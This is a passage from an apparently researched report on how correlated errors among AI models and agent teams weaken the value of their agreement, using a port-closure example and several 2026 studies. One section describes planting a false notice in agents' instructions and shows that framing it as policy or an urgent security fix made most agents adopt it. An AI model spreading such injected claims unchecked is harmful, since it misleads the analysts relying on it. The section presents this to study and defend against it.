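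The study compared 260 combinations of model, team structure and task, with the same tools and the same overall budget for text. In the independent teams, a final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. An analyst who pastes several AI summaries into one file does much the same thing.

Coordination reduced some kinds of error. In teams whose members checked one another's work, through a coordinator or debate, factual errors fell by 23% on average. Agents working alone failed to use something already established in 16% to 25% of cases, and a coordinator cut this to 8%. But the teams did not finish more tasks overall, partly because the agents used much of their budget on messages to each other.

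The results depended heavily on the kind of task. A coordinator raised the success rate on financial analysis from 35% to 63%, but cut it from 57% to 28% on planning tasks in a Minecraft setting, where independent agents managed only 17%. Agents can research a company's filings, news and operations separately, but each move in the planning tasks depends on the one before. An intelligence assessment involves both kinds of work. Agents can collect evidence about the port separately, but somebody has to consider all of it together to make the final judgment.

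### One false notice in six teams

A coordinator can also spread a mistake. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in teams of agents built with six common software frameworks. They put the claim, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on it, even in some teams that had a reviewer.

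The team's structure affected how fast the claim spread. In a chain, it moved from one agent to the next. In a star, where every worker reports to one coordinator, it spread quickly to the whole team once the coordinator adopted it. In a mesh, where agents read each other's messages freely, it reached every agent within about three steps.

In a star network, it mattered even more where the claim entered. When it started with the coordinator, it reached every agent in both frameworks tested. When it started with a worker, the infection rates were 10% and 16%. So a coordinator stops most of a single worker's errors but passes its own on to everyone. An error in the background note that every analyst receives is much more dangerous than the same error in one of fifty incoming reports.

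Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model like those for epidemics. In each round, an agent picks up the claim from each infected colleague whose output it reads, with probability β, and an infected agent drops it with probability δ. A claim that only a few agents hold will spread if

βρ > δ

Here ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how densely the agents read one another, and is 3 in a team of four where everyone reads everyone else. The best-fitting values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so the teams almost never recovered by themselves. The condition makes sense only for networks with loops, because in a strictly one-way chain ρ is zero, yet a false claim can still travel from the first agent to the last.

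Putting a false claim in an agent's instructions is a severe test, because models generally follow their instructions. When the researchers inserted the claim as an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final product, except in one setting, where it did so 47% of the time. Presenting it as company policy or an urgent security fix raised the rate to 77–100% in five of the frameworks.

The later a correction comes in a chain, the more contaminated work there is to undo. On average, an intervention at the second step came after one round of contaminated work, and an intervention at the sixth came after nearly four. The number of rounds is only a rough guide to how hard the work would be to repair.

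The researchers limited the spread with software that sits between the agents and splits each message into single claims. It compares every claim with a lineage graph, a record of where earlier claims came from and which ones have passed a check. The software returns any claim that contradicts the confirmed ones to the agent that wrote it for rewriting. On average, this kept the false claim out of the final product in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strict the checks were, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest version used about four and a half times as much text per usable result as self-review did.

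Two rival defences also kept the claim out of more than three quarters of final products, but mostly by disrupting the work. Fewer than one run in six produced a final product that was both clean and usable. Blocking rejected claims was still essential. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but let those claims through, only 3% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2% with no defence.

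## How much is agreement between several models worth?

Six yes answers about the port can justify near-certainty or count for no more than one, depending on how independent the inputs are. A 50% chance of closure means odds of 1 to 1. Each input is yes in 80% of cases when the port closes and 20% when it stays open, so the first yes multiplies the odds by 4. If the inputs are independent, each later yes does the same, and six bring the odds to 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1, which is a probability of 99.98%.

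Now suppose that all six inputs repeat one reading of the harbour master's notice. If the first is yes, the other five will be too, whether or not the port closes, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. An analyst who mistakes these copies for independent inputs will put the chance of being wrong at about one in 4,100, when it is one in five.

### When nobody knows whether the inputs are copies

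Analysts often can't tell which of these situations they are in. Suppose there is a 40% chance that all six inputs repeat one shared answer, which is as reliable as any single input, and a 60% chance that they are independent. Six yeses can then come about in two ways, and the analysts have to add them up:

P(six yeses | port closes) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.477

P(six yeses | port stays open) = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.080

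Six yeses are about six times as likely if the port closes as if it stays open, which makes the probability of closure about 86%. This is much closer to the 80% for copies than to the 99.98% for independent inputs, even though independence was initially more likely. Six independent inputs would all be wrong in only about one in 15,600 cases where the port stays open, so almost every false set of six yeses comes from copying.

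Even a slight suspicion of copying matters. If the probability of copying is 1% instead of 40%, the probability that six matching yeses are correct is 99.2%, but the chance of being wrong is still about thirty times what it would be with independent inputs.

More agreement doesn't always help, either. The table shows the effect of adding more inputs under the 40% assumption when every input is yes.

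| Inputs, all yes | Probability of closure if surely independent | Probability of closure with a 40% chance of copying | Probability, given the yeses, that they are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | – |
| 2 | 94.1% | 87.1% | 50% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 88.1% | 56% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 62% |
| 6 | 99.98% | 85.6% | 72% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 82.8% | 86% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 80.3% | 98% |

Unanimity is most informative at three inputs. Up to that point, each extra yes makes it less likely that independent inputs all gave a false alarm by coincidence. With three inputs, that coincidence happens in only 0.8% of cases where the port stays open, so further inputs can rule out little more. Copying already accounts for 94% of false unanimity at that point.

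A long run of unanimous yeses is evidence of copying. Each input misses one closure in five, so independent inputs should sometimes disagree even when the port does close. Three independent inputs would all be yes in 51% of closures, six in 26% and twenty in about 1%. After twenty yeses, the analysts can be 98% sure that all twenty repeat one answer, and their confidence in the closure is back to roughly what one answer can support.

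If one of the six answers were no instead of yes, the probability of closure would rise from 86% to 99.6%. Copies can't disagree with one another, so under these assumptions a single no proves that the six inputs are independent. The no cancels one yes, and the remaining four bring the odds to 256 to 1. This is no reason to add a token dissenter, because the result depends on the assumption that either all of the inputs are copies or none are. If five inputs are copies of one another and only the sixth is independent, a five-to-one split amounts to one yes against one no, and the probability is back at 50%.

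Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated the same effect for several other cases, including police line-ups. They used an experiment's finding that witnesses pick out the culprit 52% of the time, and estimated that witnesses pick an innocent suspect 13% of the time. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that nine witnesses in ten choose the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 has this flaw, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

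A rule in ancient Jewish law fits this result. If all 23 judges of a Sanhedrin, a religious court, voted to condemn a defendant, they had to acquit. The Talmud justifies the rule as leaving time for new arguments in the defendant's favour, but Gunn and colleagues found that it also makes rough statistical sense. Their calculation assumes that judges in a fair trial vote independently, though they acknowledge that judges who talk to each other do not.

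How far confidence falls depends on what the hidden failure does. In a badly run line-up, the witnesses' choices carry no information about guilt, so confidence falls towards 50%. In the port example, it stops falling at 80%, because the copied answers together still count as one real piece of evidence. If the failure only makes each input less accurate, without making them copies, confidence falls and then rises again as more inputs arrive.

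### Condorcet's condition

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If the members of a group vote independently and all have the same chance of being right, above 50%, then a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each input is right 80% of the time, like those about the port, a majority vote of three inputs is right 89.6% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 98% of the time.

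Votes can fail the independence condition even when voters don't influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes assuming otherwise as a tempting mistake. A secret ballot prevents influence, but the voters may still have heard the same lying witness. Similarly, six models that never see each other's output can all depend on one mistranslated word.

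One possible way to make the voters' mistakes independent is to hold fixed everything they share, including the evidence. Their remaining mistakes may well be independent. But Condorcet also requires each voter to be right more than half the time, and when the evidence is misleading, most voters will probably be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

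A small example shows how much damage it can do. Suppose the evidence is good on 80% of questions, and each model gets 95% of those right. On the other 20% the evidence is misleading, and each model gets only 20% right. Suppose also that the models err independently within each kind of question. Each model's overall accuracy is 80%, as before, but a majority of three is right 81.5% of the time and a majority of nine 80.4%. The larger group does slightly worse because it is wrong more often on the misleading questions, which outweighs its gain on the others.

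*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves a general version of this result for juries. As a jury with shared evidence grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%. If the law tolerates little doubt, no jury of any size may be able to establish guilt. If the harbour master's notices are misleading one time in ten, the majority of a thousand excellent models reading the same notice will be right about 90% of the time. Adding one satellite image would probably improve the assessment more than adding another thousand models.

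### The effective number of independent inputs

Many inputs are numerical estimates, such as how long the port will stay closed. Suppose six models each give one, and a typical estimate is off by about three days (the standard deviation of the errors). If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the average of the six has a standard deviation of only 1.2 days.

Errors that tend to go in the same direction cancel less. The correlation ρ measures this tendency: at 0, an error in one estimate gives no clue about the error in another, and at 1 the errors move in perfect step. (The letters ρ and β had other meanings in the epidemic model of the previous section.) For k estimates with the same error variance σ² (the standard deviation squared) and the same correlation between every pair, the error variance of the average is

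σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The average of n independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent inputs:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With six estimates and a correlation of 0.4, n is 6/3, or 2. The average then has a standard deviation of 2.1 days, the same as it would have with two independent estimates.

The idea comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They focused on errors that follow a bell curve, because the mathematics is manageable and the approximation is often reasonable, and they called the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, restates their result in the form above. Survey statisticians use the same formula for samples whose members resemble each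 other, and Kohli borrowed it from them to measure panels of AI models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

| Inputs | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Limit, 1/ρ | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

As k grows, the effective number rises toward an upper limit of 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.4, going from six models to a hundred adds the equivalent of about half an independent input.

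The formula assumes that all inputs are equally accurate and equally correlated. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, showed that any group of dependent experts is worth the same as some number of independent ones, but in some cases we can only put bounds on that number.

Adding a less accurate estimate can improve an average more than adding a more accurate one, if its errors are less correlated with those of the estimates already included. Averaging two estimates that each have a standard deviation of three days, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, gives a standard deviation of 2.8 days, hardly an improvement. Replacing the second estimate with a worse one, at four days, whose errors are independent of the first's gives 2.5 days. Broomell and Budescu cite a similar result from Hogarth (1978), that adding an expert who lowers the group's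 average correlation can be more valuable than adding the best remaining individual.

Pursuing low correlation for its own sake would be a mistake, though. In Broomell and Budescu's model of how experts form opinions, random noise in the experts' judgments also lowers the correlation between them. Running an AI model at a setting that makes its answers more erratic would lower the correlation without adding any information.

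In the same model, correlation between the facts that experts use plays a large role. For instance, insurers watch ship movements, so an AI model that uses insurance prices and another that tracks ships have less separate evidence than their different data suggests.

Human experts' answers are often highly correlated too. Broomell and Budescu report average correlations of 0.60 among 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who forecast its page sales, and of 0.76 to 0.79 in medical studies. Good experts' answers correlate partly because they are right, but the effective-number formula uses the correlation between errors. If the errors at *Time* were as correlated as the forecasts, the 13 people would have been worth about 1.6 independent forecasters.

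Using the effective number in place of the odds calculation can also give the wrong probability. In the port example with a 40% chance of copying, the correlation between any two inputs, given the true answer, is exactly 0.4, so the six have an effective number of 2. Two independent yeses would make the closure 94% likely, but the correct figure for the six was 86%, about what 1.3 independent yeses would give. The figures differ because the effective number describes how precise an average is over many occasions, while six yeses are one particular outcome, which raises the chance of copying above the initial 40%.

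### Two models that accept the same false claim

Organisations often have one model check another's work. The check fails silently when both models accept the same false claim, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call false agreement. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

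p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both accept 4.6% (0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09). The second model then rejects only 54% of the false claims the first accepts, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

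Correlated errors increase false agreement by a larger factor when the models are more accurate. If two models each accept only 1% of false claims and the correlation is still 0.4, both will accept about 0.4% of false claims, which is about forty times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. An organisation that upgrades its models but still multiplies their error rates together will therefore underestimate its risk by a larger factor than before.

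Still, a less correlated checker may be no improvement if it makes more mistakes. If the second model is replaced with one whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the first model's, but which accepts 20% of false claims, false agreement falls only from 4.6% to 4.4%. Gorbett and colleagues warn about this trade-off, which is a reason to measure false agreement directly instead of assuming that a model from another company will reduce it.

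Unequal error rates also make correlations harder to interpret. Two models cannot both accept a false claim more often than the more accurate one does. If the models accept 5% and 10% of false claims, the highest possible correlation between their errors is about 0.69, which occurs when the less accurate model accepts every false claim that the more accurate one does. A reader who assumes the maximum is 1 could mistake this complete overlap for a moderate one.

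The rate of false agreement is also different from the chance that an agreed claim is false, which depends on the share of incoming claims that are false. Suppose the models also wrongly reject 10% of true claims, with the same correlation of 0.4. If one incoming claim in ten is false, about 0.6% of the claims that both models accept are false. If nine in ten are false, as might happen with rumours during a crisis, the figure for the same models is 33%.

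All of this requires claims that somebody has already checked. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around that by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those they also accept the true claim, so the method detects a false agreement rate of at least 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. In the other four they reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look like a correct judgment.

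### Questions that every model gets wrong

For larger groups, the most useful figure is often the all-wrong rate β, the share of questions on which every model in the group is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses it to set a ceiling on accuracy. A procedure that always returns one of the models' answers cannot have an accuracy above 1 − β, because when every model is wrong it has no right answer to choose. This ceiling applies to majority votes, weighted votes and software that picks the most suitable model for each question. As Chen acknowledges, it was known long before language models.

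In the port example with a 40% chance of copying, all six inputs are wrong in 8% of cases, so no method of choosing among them can be right more than 92% of the time. If the six were certain to be independent, they would all be wrong in 0.0064% of cases.

A procedure that produces a new answer can be right even when every model is wrong. If two models estimate that a port will close for 8 and 12 days, and it closes for 10, both are wrong but their average is right. An analyst who checks the original notice can also find an answer that no model gave.

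Selecting among the models' answers can improve on the best single model's accuracy by at most 1 − β minus that accuracy. If the best model is right 90% of the time and β is 4%, the largest possible gain is six percentage points. A lower β raises this limit, but reaching it requires always knowing which model to believe.

Correlations between pairs of models are easier to find in published work than β, but Chen shows that they can't be used to estimate β for three or more models, because groups with identical pairwise correlations can have different all-wrong rates. The table gives two possible error patterns for three models that answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions.

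| Number of questions | Errors often in pairs | Errors alone or all together |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Each pair of models is wrong together | 8 | 8 |
| All three are right | 64 | 56 |
| Exactly one is wrong | 12 | 36 |
| Exactly two are wrong | 24 | 0 |
| All three are wrong | 0 | 8 |
| Majority vote is right | 76 | 92 |

The correlation between every pair of models is 0.25 in both columns, but β is 0% in one and 8% in the other. Majority voting is more accurate in the column with the higher β. In the column where β is 0%, errors come in pairs, so the two mistaken models outvote the correct one and the vote is less accurate than any single model. The ceiling in that column is 100%, but reaching it would require a different way of choosing among the models' answers.

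Without an answer key, an analyst may also be unable to tell the two patterns apart by how often the models agree. In both columns, all three models agree on 64 questions, and each model is the lone dissenter on 12. But in the column where errors come in pairs, the models are right on all 64, while in the other column they are wrong on 8 of them.

Chen also explains why pairwise figures become more misleading as a group grows. Suppose 2% of questions defeat every model, perhaps because all of them learned the same falsehood, and on the rest each model errs independently 10% of the time. For k models,

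β = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ᵏ

Two models are both wrong on 3% of questions and three are all wrong on 2.1%, but β, the share of questions that every model in the group gets wrong, never falls below 2%, however many models are added. Fitting a standard statistical model only to the pairwise correlations gives an estimate of β that falls towards zero as the group grows. This estimate is right for two models but too low for large groups, by a factor that increases with group size. Chen measured such a shortfall in real groups of models.

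Engineers face the same kind of floor. Encryption software often has to check whether a large number is prime, and a common test lets a non-prime through at most a quarter of the time. Repeating the test k times cuts that risk to at most 1 in 4ᵏ. But Gunn and colleagues point out that a stray memory error could make the program accept every number, and repeating the test does not reduce the risk of that. They put the chance of such an error at about 2.6 in ten trillion over a month on a computer without error correction, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk that engineers usually aim for.

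The only reliable way to estimate β is to give every model the same questions and mark the answers. This takes many questions, because it is rare for every model to get the same question wrong. Even if that never happens in 100 questions, β could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

### Which measure to use

Each of these calculations suits a different decision.

| What the analysts want to know | Measure | What they need |
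|---|---|---|
| How likely is the closure, given these six answers? | The odds calculation | The reliability of each input and how the inputs depend on each other |
| Would more estimates make an average more precise? | Effective number of independent inputs | The correlation between errors on past questions |
| How often will a second model miss the first one's mistakes? | False agreement | Both error rates and their correlation, on claims known to be false |
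| How much could voting or choosing among answers ever gain? | All-wrong rate β | Marked answers from every model to the same questions |

Past performance is a weak guide for something as rare as a port closure. It also describes the inputs on average, but the analysts need to know about these six. The 40% chance of copying was a guess, and the analysts can't tell from the yes answers alone whether copying happened.

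Tracing the inputs to their sources shows how many are independent. If all six derive from the harbour master's notice through the same translation, the probability of closure is 80%. If only four do, and the other two rest separately on ship movements and the union's announcements, the analysts have three independent yeses, which give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%.

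## How often do different models make the same mistake?

Six inputs about the port could share an error even if they came from six unrelated documents, because the models that read them may be prone to the same mistakes. Researchers test for this by giving many models the same questions, usually from a benchmark (a standard set of questions with an answer key), and comparing their wrong answers. Models from different companies share many more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent.

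Most of the models in these studies are older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on the same questions, but there is some evidence that their remaining mistakes are less independent across models.

### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. (This is not the group that reported the figure of 17.2.) They took pairs of models and counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. In the collection with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each model had picked a wrong option at random. In the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

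Random picking is a weak baseline because examiners write wrong options to be tempting, and some are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also choose the same wrong answers fairly often. More worryingly, accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than weak models did. In the 71-model collection, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average shared its wrong answers with other models about five percentage points more often.

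The overlap may be even larger in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. If this average includes questions that only one or two models missed, it overstates the overlap, because a single wrong answer counts as 100% agreement.

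A model's confidence does not reliably reveal shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both highly confident in the wrong answers they shared on graduate-level science questions. However, they shared only 12 wrong answers, and that much overlap could be chance.

Kim and colleagues also tested scoring, a common step in building an assessment. Twenty models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and people rated a quarter of the pairings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Some of this correlation comes from the human raters, because an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

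### Nine judges and 67 models

Kohli asked nine models from seven families (a family is one developer's line of models) whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each of the 1,000 questions, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes (95% CI 2.07 to 2.31). All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

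The judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If the judges' errors were independent, a unanimous answer would be wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Agreement was still informative, because unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, while the majority was right on only 63% of the questions where at least one judge dissented.

People did better on this measure. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. By the effective-number formula, these figures imply a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 between two people's errors and 0.33 to 0.39 between two models' errors. But Kohli built the human panels by drawing answers at random from the hundred people. The errors of analysts who trained together and read the same cables may be much more correlated.

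Chen tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured the all-wrong rate β directly. In the main test, Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems, and there were 17 that no model solved. The table shows this result and four others, some with fewer models.

| Questions | Missed by every model | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
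| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| Graduate-level science, no options given | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The intervals are wide because there were so few questions that every model got wrong. On MATH-500, β could plausibly be 3% or 8%, a difference that matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust a unanimous answer. Even so, the measured rate was 2.5 times what a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations (90% CI 1.7 to 3.4).

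The two science rows show how much the question format matters. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the multiple-choice questions, β rose from about zero to 12.7%. Some of the rise might come from the marking, since a panel of five AI models marked the free answers, but most of it probably comes from removing the chance of a lucky guess. If ten models guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 94% of the time. The all-wrong rate on a multiple-choice exam can therefore be low even if no model could answer many of the questions without guessing.

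### Estimates and forecasts

Numerical estimates are closer to what the port analysts need. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered 529 Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of something nobody has counted, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference.

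Each model made much the same error every time it answered a given question, so averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. All of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling their answers towards about a million. Even after removing this common trend, the correlation between two models' average errors on each question was 0.60 to 0.69.

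Discussion made shared error harder to notice. After three rounds of debate within teams running the same model, the answers were 93% less spread out, but the shared error had barely changed. Someone who saw only the final numbers might mistake their near-perfect agreement for accuracy. These were small models with their reasoning modes turned off, so the figures may not hold for the strongest ones.

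Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for people. At 0.77, the three models together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. The models may have learned some outcomes in training, but dropping the 27% of events where this looked likely gave a correlation of 0.78.

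This measure exaggerates how far the models share mistaken beliefs, because their errors on each question are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose 40% of events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing about them guess independently, with guesses that average 40% and have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, even though they share no false belief. Much of the 0.77 could similarly reflect events that were hard to predict.

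However, all three models overestimated how likely events were to happen, by averages of 7, 12 and 14 percentage points. If they also overestimated the chance of the port closing, averaging their forecasts would leave most of that bias in place.

### Why models err together

Models are usually thought to make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that large training collections often contain many factual errors, which models can repeat, although later training removes some common misconceptions. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four model families answered questions about 300 writing systems and strayed from the true frequencies in almost the same directions. The paper attributes this to web text, which it describes as the one thing the four have in common. But models from different companies also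 have similar designs and are trained in similar ways on human feedback. Spiro lists all of these as possible causes and does not try to separate them.

Spiro did find weak evidence that models pick up human biases. The models' forecasts tended to be too high or too low on the same topics as Metaculus forecasters' predictions from before ChatGPT appeared. The correlation was 0.87, but it was based on only five topics.

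A shared base model is a better-documented cause. Developers often build several products on one model, and those products can keep its mistakes. In the 349-model collection, Kim and colleagues found that a shared base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and a shared developer by 6.6. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. One appears to be an extension of the other that can also process images.

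Some models may be connected in ways users can't see. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the questions in the 71-model collection, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Someone who recorded only the company names would probably count them as two separate sources.

One model can also be trained on another's outputs, which is called distillation. This could pass on the other model's errors, but none of these studies isolates its effect. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) mention distillation as one possible reason why 38 models from 20 providers wrote such similar answers, but call this an intuition. A proper test would compare otherwise identical models trained with and without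 another model's outputs.

Models that search the web may find the same page, as several would if they all looked up the harbour master's notice. Shared pages can't explain the results on Colombian law, because Manrique and colleagues ran every model without internet access. In real work, a shared page would add to whatever errors the models already have in common, though it is unclear by how much.

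Similar prompts seem to contribute less to shared mistakes between models than one might expect. When Kohli reworded the instructions and reversed the order of the labels, the nine judges were still worth only 2.15 to 2.17 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94, apparently because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes. Prompts can still link a single model's errors across questions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found such links only when the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples. An organisation that pastes the same examples into every request may therefore be creating these links itself.

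Models can also make the same mistake because a question is hard. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and this explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. However, the questions that are hard for people are not always the ones that are hard for models.

### When the answer key is wrong

When the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong on the same question. Suppose two models independently get 5% of questions wrong, and the key is wrong on another 3%. If neither model ever gives the key's wrong answer, their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.36, although the true figure is zero. If both models' true error rates fall to 1%, the apparent correlation rises to 0.75. Faulty keys can therefore make the errors of more accurate models look more correlated, which may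 account for part of what Kim and colleagues found.

Faulty answer keys are common. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) re-examined a range of popular benchmarks and found that, on the majority of them, most of the models' apparent errors came from wrong labels or bad questions. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that later benchmarks often copy such errors from earlier ones. Land's statistical method flags suspicious questions, and 81% of those had a wrong or subjective answer in the key, compared with 3% of the rest.

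The questions that every model misses are the most suspect, because the question or its answer key may be faulty. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed 107 medical questions. One question referred to a figure that was not in the dataset. In another, all the models chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer was to check the pulse. No doctor has reviewed the 107 questions, so nobody knows how many have a wrong key. Of the five questions that all 15 models missed in the Colombian test, one required a document that the models did not have, one was ambiguous and one depended on a contested doctrine.

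Marking can be wrong even when the answer key is right. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts separated real model errors from benchmark errors and from correct answers that the marking software rejected, for example because the model had written a formula in an equivalent form. Chen's first marking program got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points, and Chen had to mark everything again.

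Wrong answer keys probably don't explain most of the overlap, though. A few per cent of wrong labels can't account for two models missing the same 22% of questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. Kohli's judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer. Wrong keys affect β most, because the all-wrong rate is only a few per cent. If half of Chen's 17 unsolved problems had wrong keys, the true β would be about half as large, and the published interval does not account for that.

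### Does it help to use several different models?

Common advice for people who worry about relying on one model is to use several from different companies. The table compares the group's majority vote with its best single model.

| Group and task | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges, first set of sentence pairs | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli, second set of sentence pairs | 84.2% | 77.7% |
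| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Kohli, choosing the better of two AI answers | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models, Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% |

Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because the researchers identified the best model after marking the answers. An analyst with a new kind of question may not know which model to trust. The 15 models in the Colombian test had an average accuracy of about 75%, so the vote was nearly ten points better than a model picked at random would be on average. Only four of the 15 beat it. Voting protects against choosing a poor model, but it does somewhat worse than the best one.

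A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in the group, in large part because models differ in accuracy and two weaker ones can outvote a strong one. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and found that the vote scored an average of ten points below the best member on a hard set of questions, and two points below on an easier mix.

Using different models does help when they are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model. The mixed group was ahead by 2.7 percentage points on average and led in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

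Tieman and Markou found a similar benefit by choosing models for how differently they write. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compressed together, after correcting for length and the characters used. Texts with a similar structure compress better together. They picked the 200 groups of five models whose members differed most and had each group vote on ten benchmarks. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equal ability. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups left more questions unanswered and were no more accurate on the questions they did answer.

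For numerical estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team made up entirely of the most accurate model.

Averaging may help forecasts more, despite the high correlation between models. Spiro reports each model's Brier score (its average squared error, where lower is better), its bias and its correlation with the others. From these figures, we can calculate that an average of the three forecasts would have scored about 0.150. The best single model scored 0.161, and the three models' individual scores averaged 0.175, so averaging gives a useful gain for very little work. The Metaculus community did much better, at 0.084, but its members could update their forecasts as news came in, while the models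 had only the question and some background.

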